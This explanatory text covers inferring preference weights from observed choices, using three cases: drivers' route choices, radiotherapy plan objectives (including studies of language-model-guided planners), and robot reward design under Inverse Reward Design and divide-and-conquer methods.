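The same inequalities can give the range of weights for which each route on a trip is best, not just the route the driver took. This is called *weight-space decomposition*. On the first trip, the free road is best for weights from 0 to 0.2, the middle route from 0.2 to 0.8 and the motorway from 0.8 to 1. A plot of each route's score against w shows these ranges. Each score is a straight line, and the best route at any weight has the lowest line.

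A driver's choice of route usually narrows down their weights more when there are more alternatives. *Preference-Based Trajectory Clustering* (Barth, Funke and Proissl, 2021) gives an example with *k* + 1 routes, numbered from 0 to *k*, where route *i* has costs of *i*² and (*k* − *i*)². Each route is best for 1/*k* of the range of weights, except the first and last, which are each best for half that. With five routes, choosing one of the middle three narrows the weight to an interval of width 0.25. With 21 routes, choosing any route except the first or last narrows it to an interval of width 0.05.

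With more than two objectives, the regions meet along edges and at corners, which are harder to find. For linear problems, *A Novel Method to Decompose the Weights in the Weighted Sum Method* (Vakili and Shahsavanpour Ahl, 2026) solves one linear problem for each corner of the front, which gives the tilts of the front's flat faces. Each tilt is a set of weights under which every outcome on that face ties, so it is a corner where regions meet.

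Knowing the regions also helps someone who is still choosing. Alves and Clímaco (2001), in *Indifference Sets of Reference Points in Multi-Objective Integer Linear Programming*, point out that a decision maker who knows them can avoid settings that would only produce the same solution again, and can see how far a setting can change before the solution does. In their method the user sets target values instead of weights, and the regions are hard to compute in full because they often have hollows, which regions of weights do not.

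A road network has too many routes to write down every inequality, so Barth and colleagues use *corner cutting* instead. On the driver's first trip, their method would start with the whole range of weights, whose corners are 0 and 1. At w = 0 only the toll matters, so a route planner returns the free road, which beats the middle route at every weight below 0.2. The method cuts off that part of the range. At w = 1 the planner returns the motorway, which beats the middle route at every weight above 0.8, so the method cuts off that part too. At the new corners, 0.2 and 0.8, no route beats the middle one, so the method stops.

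With three costs, the starting region is a triangle and the cuts are straight lines. On a German road network with about four million junctions and other points, Barth and colleagues computed the consistent weight sets for 10,000 artificial routes in 55 seconds. These sets had fewer than five corners on average.

### Splitting Danish car trips

Real drivers often take routes that no weights explain. *Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* (Barth, Jepsen and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,306,392 car trips recorded in Denmark from 2012 to 2014. It described each road by its travel time, congestion, number of intersections and how built-up its surroundings were, and scaled each measure to an average of 1. The scaling was the same for every trip, so a given set of weights always meant the same exchange rates between them.

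Only 590,251 trips, or 45 per cent, were optimal under any single set of weights. One common reason the others were not is that the driver stopped along the way. For example, someone who takes the fastest route to a supermarket and then the fastest route home cares only about time on both legs, but the whole trip is not the fastest way home.

The researchers therefore split trips into segments. Starting at the beginning of a trip, their algorithm finds the longest stretch that is optimal under some set of weights, marks its end and starts again from there. To test a stretch, it picks some weights and finds the best route under them. If that route is better than the one driven, the algorithm adds an inequality requiring the driven stretch to be at least as good, then looks for new weights that satisfy all the inequalities. It stops when the driven stretch is optimal or no weights satisfy all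 the inequalities. Always taking the longest possible stretch gives the fewest segments, because every part of an optimal route is optimal under the same weights.

To test whether the dividing points matched real breaks between trips, the researchers joined consecutive trips by the same vehicle that were separated by short breaks of 3 to 33 minutes. This gave 190,199 longer trips, in which the algorithm had to find the breaks from the routes alone. It placed a dividing point at the exact location of 58 per cent of the breaks, and within two road segments of more than 80 per cent.

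They also compared the four costs with travel time alone on the 60,249 joined trips that every version of the method could split. The algorithm used 2.39 dividing points per known break with all four costs and 2.83 with travel time alone. Adding costs can never increase the number of segments, because the algorithm can still put all the weight on travel time. But the reduction is small, and the algorithm found slightly more of the breaks exactly when it used travel time alone. Some of the extra points, beyond the known breaks, may also mark real events, as one did at a detour to a petrol station.

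A dividing point doesn't show that the driver's preference changed. The algorithm can give each segment its own weights, but it also has to split the supermarket trip, even though the driver's preference is the same throughout.

For routes with no consistent weights, the researchers found the weights under which the driven route came closest to being optimal. On average, the best route under the recovered weights covered 74 per cent of the driven route, compared with 70 per cent for the fastest route. But the researchers tested each set of weights on the same trip they had fitted it to, so the figures don't show how well the weights would predict the driver's next trip. Barth, Jepsen and colleagues also warn against comparing the recovered weights between drivers. Two people with identical preferences who took the same route could receive different weights, because the software may return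 any weights consistent with that route.

### One weight for a trip, or several for many trips

Weights that change from segment to segment are of little use for planning a new route. In *Inferring routing preferences from user-generated trajectories using a compression criterion*, Forsch, Oehrlein and colleagues (2023) therefore split a trip into segments but require the same weight throughout, choosing the weight that needs the fewest segments. This suits leisure rides, which often start and end at home. No positive weights can explain such a ride as a whole, because the optimal route would be to stay at home.

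Forsch and colleagues applied the method to 2,750 routes from cyclists around Cologne, using the distance on signposted cycle routes and the distance on other roads as the two costs. One 10-kilometre ride needed four dividing points for any weight between 0.511 and 0.607, and five for equal weights, which give the shortest route. They take this interval to mean that the cyclist would ride between 4 and 54 per cent further to stay on signposted routes. More than half of the rides needed five segments or fewer, and almost 40 per cent suggested a willingness to ride 50 per cent further for a signposted route. However, the cost formulas printed in the article imply that weights above 0.5 mean avoiding signposted routes. The reported preference for signposted routes therefore depends on the article's description being right and the formulas containing a slip.

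Another approach keeps whole trips and allows several sets of weights. Barth and colleagues look for the smallest number of sets that together explain every trip in a collection. For the driver's three trips, two weights are enough, such as 0.3 and 0.7. The first trip fits both, the second only 0.3 and the third only 0.7. They suggest that groups of trips that share a weight might correspond to commuting and leisure, or to fast and relaxed drivers. *Inferring Routing Preferences of Bicyclists from Sparse Sets of Trajectories* (Oehrlein, Förster and colleagues, 2018) also starts from the fact that groups of cyclists differ, so one set of weights is unlikely to fit trips pooled from many people.

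The smallest number of sets of weights that can explain a group of routes can be far lower than the number of preferences behind them. Barth and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 artificial car routes, each generated from its own random set of weights, and found that 53 sets explained them all. On a cycling network with different costs, it took 177 sets. Many of the simulated drivers had different preferences that made no difference to their choices on the trips they made.

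Some methods allow for both error and differences between people. Hasada and Honma (2026), in *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours*, studied 2,931 holiday car tours in Hokkaido, Japan. They fixed the weight on travel cost and inferred how much each destination was worth to visitors. No single set of values made every tour optimal, so their method sorted the tours into three groups with different values and measured how far each tour still fell short of optimal. The values did not correlate with the number of visits in the same data, but they correlated moderately (0.40) with tourist arrivals in a separate survey, which is some evidence that they reflect more than the tours used to calculate them. *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems* (2025) learns a distribution of route costs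 instead of using a fixed number of groups.

### When no weights fit

No single weight fits all three of the driver's trips. The simplest explanation is that the driver's preference changed, perhaps because they were in no hurry on the second trip and late for work on the third. But enough sets of weights can fit almost any series of choices, so researchers need to test this explanation on new trips. They could record the purpose and time of each trip, infer one range of weights from the commutes alone, and check whether it predicts later commutes. *A Two-Level Plackett-Luce Model for preference modeling in smart mobility platforms* (2026) allows for such changes by letting the weights depend on the person and the situation.

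A missing criterion could also be responsible. Perhaps it was raining on the third trip and the driver disliked the wet country roads. If the driver's weight on time is 0.3, the motorway scores 7 on the third trip, the middle route 4 and the free road 3. The driver would choose the motorway only if the rain made the middle route worse by at least 3 points and the free road by at least 4, equivalent to about €4.30 and €5.70. Forsch and colleagues mention a similar problem with their cyclists, who may have wanted scenery or light traffic and found both on signposted routes. Habit could also explain the driver's choice. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments* (2023) found that both inertia and preference significantly affected which routes people took from day to day.

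To test for a missing criterion, researchers would vary it while keeping times and tolls the same, for example by comparing the driver's choices on wet and dry days. They could also add it as a third criterion, but they would have to check the result on trips other than the ones that led them to suspect it. Otherwise they could explain any choice by assuming a suitable hidden criterion.

The driver may also have made a mistake, or the data may be wrong. Barth, Jepsen and colleagues found one apparently meaningless dividing point that seemed to come from a poor estimate of travel times. A model can allow for mistakes by making worse routes less likely instead of impossible. In the Plackett–Luce model, a weight is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one route over another that differs by one unit of a single cost. Suppose each extra point of score divides the odds by about 2.7, and the driver's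 weight on time is 0.4. On the third trip, the middle route and the free road both score 4 and the motorway scores 6, so the driver would take the motorway about 6 per cent of the time. Repeating the trip would help to test this weight, because taking the motorway once would be unsurprising but taking it every other day would not. Repetition can't, however, narrow the consistent weight set of a driver who always chooses the best route. Telling the driver the exact times and tolls beforehand would show whether a false belief caused the choice.

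A nonlinear preference is a poor explanation for these trips. The second and third trips have the same routes, so any fixed preference over minutes and euros ranks them the same way both times. It could produce both choices only if the motorway and the free road tied for best. They do tie if the driver's dislike of a route is the square root of its extra minutes plus the square root of its toll. Both then score 3.2 on the second and third trips, and the middle route scores 4. The middle route also has the lowest score on the first trip, which matches the driver's choice. But raising the motorway toll by a few cents would break the tie, and the driver should then take the free road every time.

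Non-linearity is more plausible when even a single trip rules out every set of linear weights. Suppose the middle route takes 6 extra minutes and costs €6, and the driver chooses it over the same motorway and free road. As in the workshop, no weights can explain this choice, but minimising the square of the minutes plus the square of the euros can. Researchers could test this on a day when roadworks near the start add 20 minutes to every route. With linear weights, the choice can't change, because every score rises by 20w. With squares, the motorway scores 500, the middle route 712 and the free road 900, so the driver should switch to the motorway.

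The choices of a driver with the position reading in mind would also reveal no consistent weight on that trip. This driver wants a route that uses equal shares of the time range and the toll range. If a fourth route takes 8 extra minutes and costs €4, the driver still chooses the route with 6 minutes and €6, which is 60 per cent of the way along both ranges. If the free road then slows to 30 extra minutes, the chosen route is 20 per cent along the time range and 60 per cent along the toll range, while the fourth route is 27 and 40 per cent along them. The driver would switch to the fourth route because its shares are now closer to equal, although neither route has changed. A driver with any fixed preference over minutes and euros, linear or not, would have no reason to switch.

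## Radiotherapy plans whose weights differ from patient to patient

A radiotherapy plan, like a route, is a compromise between competing aims. The planner wants the full dose to reach the tumour and as little as possible to reach the organs around it. Planning software usually combines these aims in a weighted sum. Researchers have worked backwards from past treatments to find weights that fit them, and these weights vary greatly between patients.

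### One set of weights on different anatomies

The machine sends radiation from several directions, and software chooses how strong each part of each beam should be. It might do so by minimising

score = w_T × tumour underdose + w_R × rectum overdose + w_B × bladder overdose

Doses are in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation. The software targets the *planning target volume*, the tumour plus a safety margin. In prostate cancer, this margin can overlap the nearby rectum or bladder. Each patient is therefore a separate problem instance, with a Pareto front that depends on the shapes and positions of the organs.

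Suppose we measure the target's underdose as the squared shortfall below 60 Gy, and the rectum's overdose as the squared excess above 40 Gy. If a patient's target doesn't touch the rectum, the whole target may be able to receive 60 Gy. In another patient the two overlap, so both aims apply to the same tissue. With a weight of 3 on the tumour and 1 on the rectum, the best dose *x* in the overlap minimises 3(60 − *x*)² + (*x* − 40)², which gives 55 Gy. Raising it to 59 Gy requires a weight of 19 on the tumour. Planners can avoid this particular problem by making the tumour dose a requirement instead of a weighted aim.

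Sparing one organ can still mean giving another a higher dose. Suppose the tumour always gets its full dose, and a planner can only shift the remaining radiation between the rectum and the bladder. Let *t* run from 0, which spares the bladder completely, to 1, which spares the rectum completely. The avoidable average doses are *r*(1 − *t*)² for the rectum and *bt*² for the bladder, so the workshop's formula applies again. The clinic accepts up to 8 Gy of avoidable dose in each organ.

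| Patient | Largest avoidable dose, *r* and *b* (Gy) | Rectum and bladder doses at equal weights (Gy) | Weights on the rectum that meet both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20 | 5.0, 5.0 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 2 | 40, 20 | 4.4, 8.9 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 8.9, 4.4 | 0.54 to 0.62 |

Equal weights work for patient 1 but give patient 2 too much bladder dose and patient 3 too much rectum dose. No single weight suits all three, because the ranges of acceptable weights for patients 2 and 3 don't overlap. Patient 2 has the more exposed rectum but needs a lower weight on it, just as the workshop's large job needed a lower weight on scrap to end up in the middle.

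On the exchange-rate reading, the equal-weights plan for patient 2 could still be right. It gives the lowest total avoidable dose, 13.3 Gy, and if a gray does the same harm in either organ at any dose level, the lower total justifies an extra 0.9 Gy in the bladder. The clinic's limits imply that it doesn't, because under them dose above 8 Gy is worse than dose below it. Adding up doses across patients would not show which plan is right either, since a gray saved in one patient's rectum does not help another patient.

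### Working backwards from an imperfect plan

*Inverse Optimization* (2021), a review of the field, describes how researchers learn such weights from past treatments. Chan, Craig, Lee and Sharpe did this in 2014 with data from prostate cancer patients. A delivered plan is harder to explain than a route, because the software chooses beam strengths from a continuous range and people adjust plans by trial and error. The plan may be slightly worse than optimal under every set of weights. The consistent weight set is then empty, even though the planner had clear aims.

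The remedy is to look for the weights under which the plan comes closest to being optimal. Write x̂ for the delivered plan and fₖ for the objectives, and let z(w) be the lowest weighted sum that any feasible plan achieves under weights w. The task is then to choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

error(w) = Σ wₖ fₖ(x̂) − z(w)

The error is how much the delivered plan's score exceeds the best possible score under those weights. If it is zero, the plan is optimal for them.

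The calculation looks awkward, because z(w) is itself the answer to an optimisation problem that changes with the weights. For linear problems, duality avoids this. Suppose the planning problem is to minimise **w**ᵀ**Cx** subject to **Ax** ≥ **b** and **x** ≥ 0, where each row of **C** is one objective. Any **y** ≥ 0 with **A**ᵀ**y** ≤ **C**ᵀ**w** gives a lower bound, **b**ᵀ**y**, on the best score, and the highest such bound equals the best score. So the software can choose the weights and the bound together by minimising

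**w**ᵀ**Cx̂** − **b**ᵀ**y**

subject to those conditions. This is a single linear problem, about as hard as making a plan in the first place.

Suppose patient 2's delivered plan gives 7.0 Gy to the rectum and 7.8 Gy to the bladder, within both limits but not on the front. A weight of about 0.43 on the rectum gives the smallest error, 0.6 Gy. A plan with 6.4 and 7.2 Gy would have reduced the dose to each organ by the same 0.6 Gy. The smallest error always equals the largest amount by which some feasible plan could improve every objective at once, provided that the set of attainable outcomes and everything worse is convex.

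The error can also be expressed as a ratio, which avoids comparing raw amounts across objectives with different units. For the same plan, both doses can be cut by the same percentage, up to 8 per cent, and the recovered weight is still about 0.43. *Gamma knife knowledge-based planning with isocenter selection*, a 2026 study of a focused form of radiation treatment, minimises this kind of relative error, starting from a predicted dose instead of a delivered one. Its planning problem was too large, and the predictions too noisy, for exact methods, so the researchers simplified it to a linear problem before recovering the weights.

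A small error doesn't mean the weights are precise. For patient 2, any rectum weight from 0.37 to 0.49 keeps the error below 0.7 Gy, which is hardly more than the minimum. An error of zero also doesn't prove that a plan was good. If a planner had spared the rectum completely, regardless of the dose to the bladder, a weight of 1 on the rectum and 0 on the bladder would give an error of zero.

### Predicting weights from a scan

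Recovered weights are of little use to a new patient unless they can be predicted from something known before treatment. Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting objective function weights from patient anatomy in prostate IMRT treatment planning*, tried to predict them from a single measure of anatomy. They recovered weights from the historical plans of 24 prostate patients. The tops of the two thigh bones needed about 1 per cent of the weight each, while the weights on the bladder and the rectum varied greatly. The team therefore fixed the weight on each bone at 1 per cent, predicted the rectum's weight and gave the bladder the rest.

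Lee and colleagues predicted the weights with a regression on one ratio. They expanded the target by 1 cm in their calculations and took the ratio between the volumes of rectum and bladder that fell inside it. To test the method, they left out one patient at a time, fitted the regression to the other 23 and predicted the missing patient's weights. They used the average of all the patients' weights as the fixed alternative.

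On average, the predicted weights were six times closer to the recovered weights than the average weights were. The doses were also close. Planners often measure the share of an organ that receives at least a certain dose, written V70 for 70 Gy. For every patient, V54.3 and V70 for the bladder and rectum under the predicted weights were within 5 percentage points of their values under the recovered weights. This comparison used plans made from the recovered weights rather than the plans the hospital delivered, so it leaves out any error from the inverse step.

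Boutilier and colleagues (2015), in *Models for predicting objective function weights in prostate cancer IMRT*, repeated the exercise with 315 patients and compared the results with the clinical plans. They measured the overlap at several expansions of the target and how quickly it grew as the target expanded. The most useful measures were the overlap at 0.4 cm and the rate of growth for the rectum at 0.1 cm. They tried two forms of logistic regression, which keeps predicted weights between 0 and 1, and a nearest-neighbour method, which uses weights from earlier patients with similar anatomy. The three methods did about equally well, and all were statistically significantly better than the population average on a range of clinical measures.

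| Measure | Improvement of logistic regression over average weights |
|---|---|
| Bladder weight, compared with the recovered weight | 73% |
| Rectum weight, compared with the recovered weight | 74% |
| Rectum V70, compared with the clinical plan | 35% closer |
| Bladder V70, compared with the clinical plan | 29% closer |

The improvement in dose is less than half the improvement in weights. Part of the reason may be that different weights often give similar plans. Another is that even the recovered weights don't reproduce a clinical plan exactly, so better predictions can't close the whole gap. The figures measure resemblance to what clinicians did, not benefit to patients.

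The population average is also a poor choice of fixed weights. If the recovered weights for the three patients in the example were 0.50, 0.42 and 0.58, their average would be 0.50, which breaks a limit for patients 2 and 3. Using two weights, 0.4 and 0.6, would do much better, since 0.4 suits patients 1 and 2 and 0.6 suits patients 1 and 3.

Goli, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *A small number of objective function weight vectors is sufficient*, developed this idea for real patients. For each patient, they used inverse optimisation to find the region of weights that leads to an acceptable plan. A large region means the patient's plan is not very sensitive to the weights. They then looked for five sets of weights such that every patient would get a high-quality plan from at least one of them. For 315 patients from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, the resulting plans were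 comparable to those made with each patient's own recovered weights, and sometimes better.

So clinics may not need 315 different sets of weights, or a very accurate prediction for each patient. They still need to choose among the five sets, for example by making all five plans and comparing them. The result also suggests that small differences between recovered weights may not mean much, because the same set might have served two patients with different weights equally well.

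### Weights in newer automated planners

Recent systems still set weights for each patient, but many no longer try to get them right in advance. A language model makes a plan, reads the resulting doses, changes the weights and tries again, much as a human planner would. *Local large language model-guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning* (Nusrat, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system, called SAGE, on 17 prostate patients. The beam directions and the definitions of the objectives stayed fixed. The language model started afresh with each patient. Every weight began at 1, and the model could change it to any whole number from 1 to 200 over ten rounds.

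The instructions for all 17 patients were that at least 95 per cent of the target had to receive 58.5 Gy, and that sparing the organs came second. SAGE therefore applied the same policy to every patient but could arrive at different weights for each.

The most elaborate version used a larger language model that could look up its previous attempts on the same patient. All of its plans counted as clinically acceptable, though a plan could miss a limit and still count if the hospital's plan for that patient had missed it too. Tumour coverage did not differ significantly from that of the hospital's plans.

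| Share of the organ receiving at least the stated dose, average | Trial limit | Clinical plans | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penile bulb, 22 Gy | below 50% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| Rectum, 20 Gy | below 85% | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| Bladder, 40 Gy | below 50% | 22.8% | 24.7% |

Both sets of plans met these limits on average, but SAGE spared the penile bulb more, while the clinical plans spared the rectum and bladder more. All three differences were statistically significant, so the limits alone don't determine the trade-off. Nusrat and colleagues didn't create any plans with one fixed set of weights for all patients, so the study doesn't show how much the individual tuning contributed.

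Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A virtual physicist framework integrating dose prediction and large language models*, came closer to isolating it. They used 50 cervical cancer patients for training, 10 for validation and 10 for the final test. Every plan started with a weight of 100 on the target and 30 on each organ. In one version, a model predicted achievable doses from the patient's scan, and the software used these as goals without changing the weights. In the full version, a language model then adjusted both the goals and the weights for up to 20 rounds, while fixed rules blocked unsafe changes.

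The full version gave significantly lower doses to the bladder, the rectum and the tops of the thigh bones than the version with predicted goals alone. But because the language model could change goals as well as weights, the gain can't be credited to the weights. Goals and weights are partly interchangeable. If a planner lowers the bladder dose at which the penalty starts, the software protects the bladder more, even if its weight stays the same. A system that uses the same weights for every patient may therefore still tailor its trade-offs to each patient through its dose goals.

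Other recent planners also adjust both the weights and the dose goals. GPT-RadPlan, described in the 2026 review *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy*, does this for each new patient after learning from three approved plans. In *Human-like AI-based auto-field-in-field whole-brain radiotherapy treatment planning*, Jafar, Qin and colleagues (2026) predict patient-specific planning settings from the geometry of the target and nearby organs, as the earlier studies did with weights.

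### Different wishes or different fronts

*Inverse Optimization* discusses the radiotherapy studies under personalised decision making, alongside work that infers patients' own preferences from when they would accept a donated liver. In radiotherapy, it is less clear whether the preferences are personal. Clinicians might want different things for different patients, or they might want the same thing for everyone and need different weights to get it.

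The three example patients show that the second explanation can be correct. If the clinician always wants equal avoidable doses in the rectum and the bladder, the rectum weight must be 0.50 for patient 1, 0.41 for patient 2 and 0.59 for patient 3. Someone who saw only the weights might conclude that the clinician cared least about patient 2's rectum, though the clinician applied the same rule to all three patients.

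The evidence does fit poorly with the hypothesis that clinicians applied a single fixed exchange rate between bladder and rectum dose, as the objectives measure it. If they had, the recovered weights should be roughly the same for every patient whose plan fits only a narrow range of weights. Lee and colleagues found that the weights varied greatly. Some of that variation could come from plans that fit a wide range of weights, and Goli and colleagues' work suggests that such ranges can be substantial. But in the larger study, average weights also gave doses further from the clinical plans, which would be surprising if all the variation came from such plans.

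The fact that anatomy predicts the weights is weaker evidence for a constant goal than it seems. It fits with clinicians keeping the same goal while the Pareto front changes from patient to patient, but it fits equally well with a clinician who sees on a scan that the rectum will be hard to protect and decides to settle for less. It mainly counts against the idea that the differences are all due to things a scan doesn't show, such as a patient's wishes or a planner's habits.

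A more direct test would hold the doses constant and change the patient. For example, researchers could ask a clinician to choose, first for patient 2 and then for patient 3, between a plan with 7 Gy in each organ and one with 6.2 Gy in the rectum and 8 Gy in the bladder. Both plans are possible for both patients. A clinician with one goal for everybody should make the same choice each time, provided the tumour dose and everything else that matters are the same. If the choice changes, the clinician's preference has changed too, since differences between the fronts can't explain it.

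The reverse test would keep the scan and change the patient's history. If the clinician gives the rectum more protection on learning that the patient has bowel disease, the new weights reflect a different preference, because the front hasn't changed. Giving several clinicians the same scan, software and list of objectives would show how much of the variation comes from the person planning. Nusrat and colleagues warn that the weights in their clinical plans can't be compared directly with SAGE's, because the human planners used their own sets of objectives.

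Researchers could also use existing records to fit one rule for all patients, such as a penalty that rises steeply with dose, and test how well it predicts the plans of patients they had set aside. If it did as well as weights predicted separately for each patient, there would be little reason to assume that the clinicians' goals had changed. Written instructions would provide another check. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* (2026) describes planning software that reads a physician's instructions, including firm limits on dose and looser requests such as giving priority to preventing a dry mouth. If two patients' instructions differ in these limits or requests, the clinician has asked for different things, but if the instructions match and only the weights differ, the anatomy is the more likely reason.

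## Designing one robot reward for several environments

A hospital can give each patient a separate set of weights and check every plan before treatment, but a robot usually uses one set of weights in environments its designer has never seen. Each environment is a separate problem instance. The weights define the robot's *reward*, the score it tries to maximise. Many robot rewards are weighted sums of *features*, which are measured properties of a route such as its length or its distance from people.

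### Two parks and a third

Suppose a delivery robot crosses parks, and its designer wants it to keep off the grass unless the way round is much longer. The reward is

reward = −(metres on the path + *g* × metres on grass)

The designer would accept 6 extra metres of path to avoid a metre of grass, but doesn't know that the number is 6. So the designer tries values of *g* in simulation until the robot takes the right route in two parks.

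| Park | Straight across (metres of grass) | Way round (metres of path) | Route the designer wants | Values of *g* that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | Way round | above 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | Straight across | below 8 |
| 3, not tested | 10 | 50 | Way round | above 5 |

Any value between 3 and 8 looks right in the first two parks, and the designer chooses 4. In the third park, the robot compares a penalty of 40 for the grass with 50 for the path, so it crosses the grass. At the designer's own rate, the penalty for crossing would be 60, and the robot should have taken the path. More testing in the first two parks would not have exposed the mistake.

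The mistake costs 10 points in the third park and nothing in the other two. This loss is called *regret*, the gap between the robot's behaviour and the best available behaviour when the true weights score both. Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-Based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multiobjective Robot Planning Problems*, use it to decide which weights are worth trying. They define the regret of planning with weights **w′** when the true weights are **w** as

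regret(**w′** | **w**) = **w** · **f**(s(**w′**)) − **w** · **f**(s(**w**))

where s(**w**) is the best route under weights **w** and **f** lists that route's costs. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the weights that the current set serves worst, and it gives a bound on the regret that remains.

One use of weights is to prepare a set of routes for a person to choose from. Evenly spaced weights do this badly. For a vehicle with a limited turning circle that trades a short route against a smooth one, they produced several near-identical routes and left a large gap in the Pareto front. SURF corrects such gaps by spacing outcomes evenly along the front, whereas Botros and colleagues aim for a small loss at every exchange rate between the objectives. On a nearly straight front, where distant outcomes score almost the same, a few weights may be enough to keep that loss small. With either method,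 a new park may need a new set of weights.

As in the workshop, no weighted sum will select the route the designer wants if that route lies in a hollow of the front. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023, *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*) found a wider range of trade-offs in simulated planning problems by minimising the largest weighted objective, much as the Chebyshev score does.

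### Treating the stated weights as evidence

The designer of the park robot wrote 4 but would have been just as satisfied with 6 in both test parks. A robot that knew which parks the designer had used could work this out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method. Their robot treats the stated weights as evidence about the true ones, on the assumption that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

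P(**w̃** | **w**, M) ∝ exp(β × E[**w** · **φ**])

Here **w̃** is the stated set of weights, **w** the true set and M the training environment. The vector **φ** holds the feature totals of the route that the robot would take in M under the stated weights, and E denotes an average over the routes it might take. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

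P(**w** | **w̃**, M) ∝ P(**w**) × exp(β × E[**w** · **φ**]) / Z(**w**)

The first factor, P(**w**), is the probability of **w** before the designer wrote anything. Z(**w**) adds up the exponential term for every set of weights the designer could have written. This sum matters because good behaviour is weak evidence if almost any weights would have produced it.

Suppose the designer could have written a grass weight of 2, 4 or 10, and the true weight is 2, 4, 6 or 10 with equal probability. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out, the true reward doesn't have to be one the designer could have written. The results below assume that the robot always takes the best route under the stated weight and that β is 0.1 per point.

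| True weight on grass | Chance that the designer writes 4 | Probability once the robot has been given 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 4 | 72% | 37% |
| 6 | 84% | 43% |
| 10 | 12% | 6% |

A true weight of 6 is slightly more likely than 4, although the designer wrote 4. If the true weight were 6, the designer would have been more careful to avoid the alternatives to writing 4, because each would have lost at least 20 points over the two parks. If it were 4, writing 2 instead would have lost only 10 points.

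Maximising the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weight, which is just under 5, so the robot would still cross the grass in the third park, by a very narrow margin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues preferred to plan for the worst case among the likely weights. Across all four candidate weights, the penalty for crossing could be as high as 100, while the penalty for going round is always 50, so the robot goes round, as the designer wanted. It would do so even if it ignored the unlikely weight of 10, because the penalty for crossing is 60 at a weight of 6.

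The method makes more difference when the designer has forgotten a feature. In the researchers' example, a designer expects a robot to meet only dirt and grass on its way to a target, and writes a reward that favours dirt. The robot then comes across lava. The training map contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The stated weight, zero by default, therefore gives no information about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava, while one that plans for the worst case goes round it because lava might be very bad.

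A second example uses two sensors that always agreed during training. Putting all the weight on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot can't infer which one the designer meant it to rely on. In the new environment, one sensor classifies lava as the target and the other classifies it as grass. The cautious robot heads for the real target, which both sensors classify correctly.

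The tests measured how often the robot touched lava on maps that were 5 per cent lava. In the two simple examples, the robot using the method reliably avoided it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked about as well when they fitted the reward directly to those measurements. Both the method and the literal robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which made the literal robot touch lava more often. The method did worse because it had to explain routes planned on the labels with a weighted sum of the raw measurements, and the labels are not a linear function of those measurements.

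Subtracting a constant from a feature can also change which option worst-case planning selects, although it never changes which option has the best weighted sum. If the robot measures every feature relative to one particular action, that action always scores zero, and the robot will choose it unless another action scores better under every likely set of weights. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average of the features in the training environment.

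Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead. Their experiments had no human designers, because the researchers supplied the stated rewards themselves. The method also assumes that some fixed set of weights expresses what the designer wants. If the designer wanted a route halfway between the shortest and the least grassy in every park, there would be no such weights for the robot to infer.

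### Tuning one environment at a time

Designers often find that changing a weight corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment and spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a different reward for each environment and left it to software to combine them. The formula multiplies the evidence from all *N* environments:

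P(**w** | **w̃**₁, …, **w̃**_N) ∝ P(**w**) × P(**w̃**₁ | **w**, M₁) × … × P(**w̃**_N | **w**, M_N)

The park robot's designer could write a weight of 100 for the first park and 1 for the second, while wanting the same thing in both. Each weight gives the right route in its own park, but their average, 50.5, would send the robot the long way round the second park. If the weights are instead treated as evidence of what the designer wants, the first suggests that the true weight is above 3 and the second that it is below 8.

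Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people, who used sliders to set the weights for a robot on a grid with different kinds of terrain. Each person designed rewards for the same five environments, first a separate reward for each and then one reward for all five. To allow comparison with a true reward, the researchers showed people the route that the true reward produced and asked them to reproduce that route. They then measured regret on 100 new environments. A second study, with 60 people and a simulated robot arm, used four features: the distances from the arm's tip to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. That study was partly meant to check that the result held for a more realistic robot, and it did.

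Over the two studies, people who designed rewards separately found it easier and took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and regret was 69.8 per cent lower. Part of the benefit might have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from dividing up the work, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single joint reward. This reduced the joint reward's regret on the grid, but separate design remained significantly better in both studies.

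Three further grid experiments, with 80 people each, tested when the advantage appears. The average advantage was smaller, at 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret, and it depended on the following conditions.

| Condition | Effect on the advantage of separate design |
|---|---|
| Each environment has 3 or 4 of the 5 terrains | Clearest advantage |
| Each has only 2, or all 5 | About the same as joint design |
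| Five environments | Significant saving of time |
| Three, seven or nine environments | No significant saving of time, but still lower regret |

With two terrains, the trade-off is easy either way, and with all five, every environment is as complicated as the whole problem.

The researchers also measured the intended route's consistent weight set in each environment and how much these sets overlap. People tuned the weights faster in environments with large sets. But small sets and small overlaps led to lower regret in new environments, because they leave fewer wrong weights that look right. An environment that is slow to tune is therefore often useful to include.

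In the study, people could see the route they were supposed to produce, and a fixed set of weights was guaranteed to produce it in every environment. This made the task easier than real reward design, where designers first have to decide what they want and have no guarantee that a weighted sum can express it.

### What a crash costs in driving rewards

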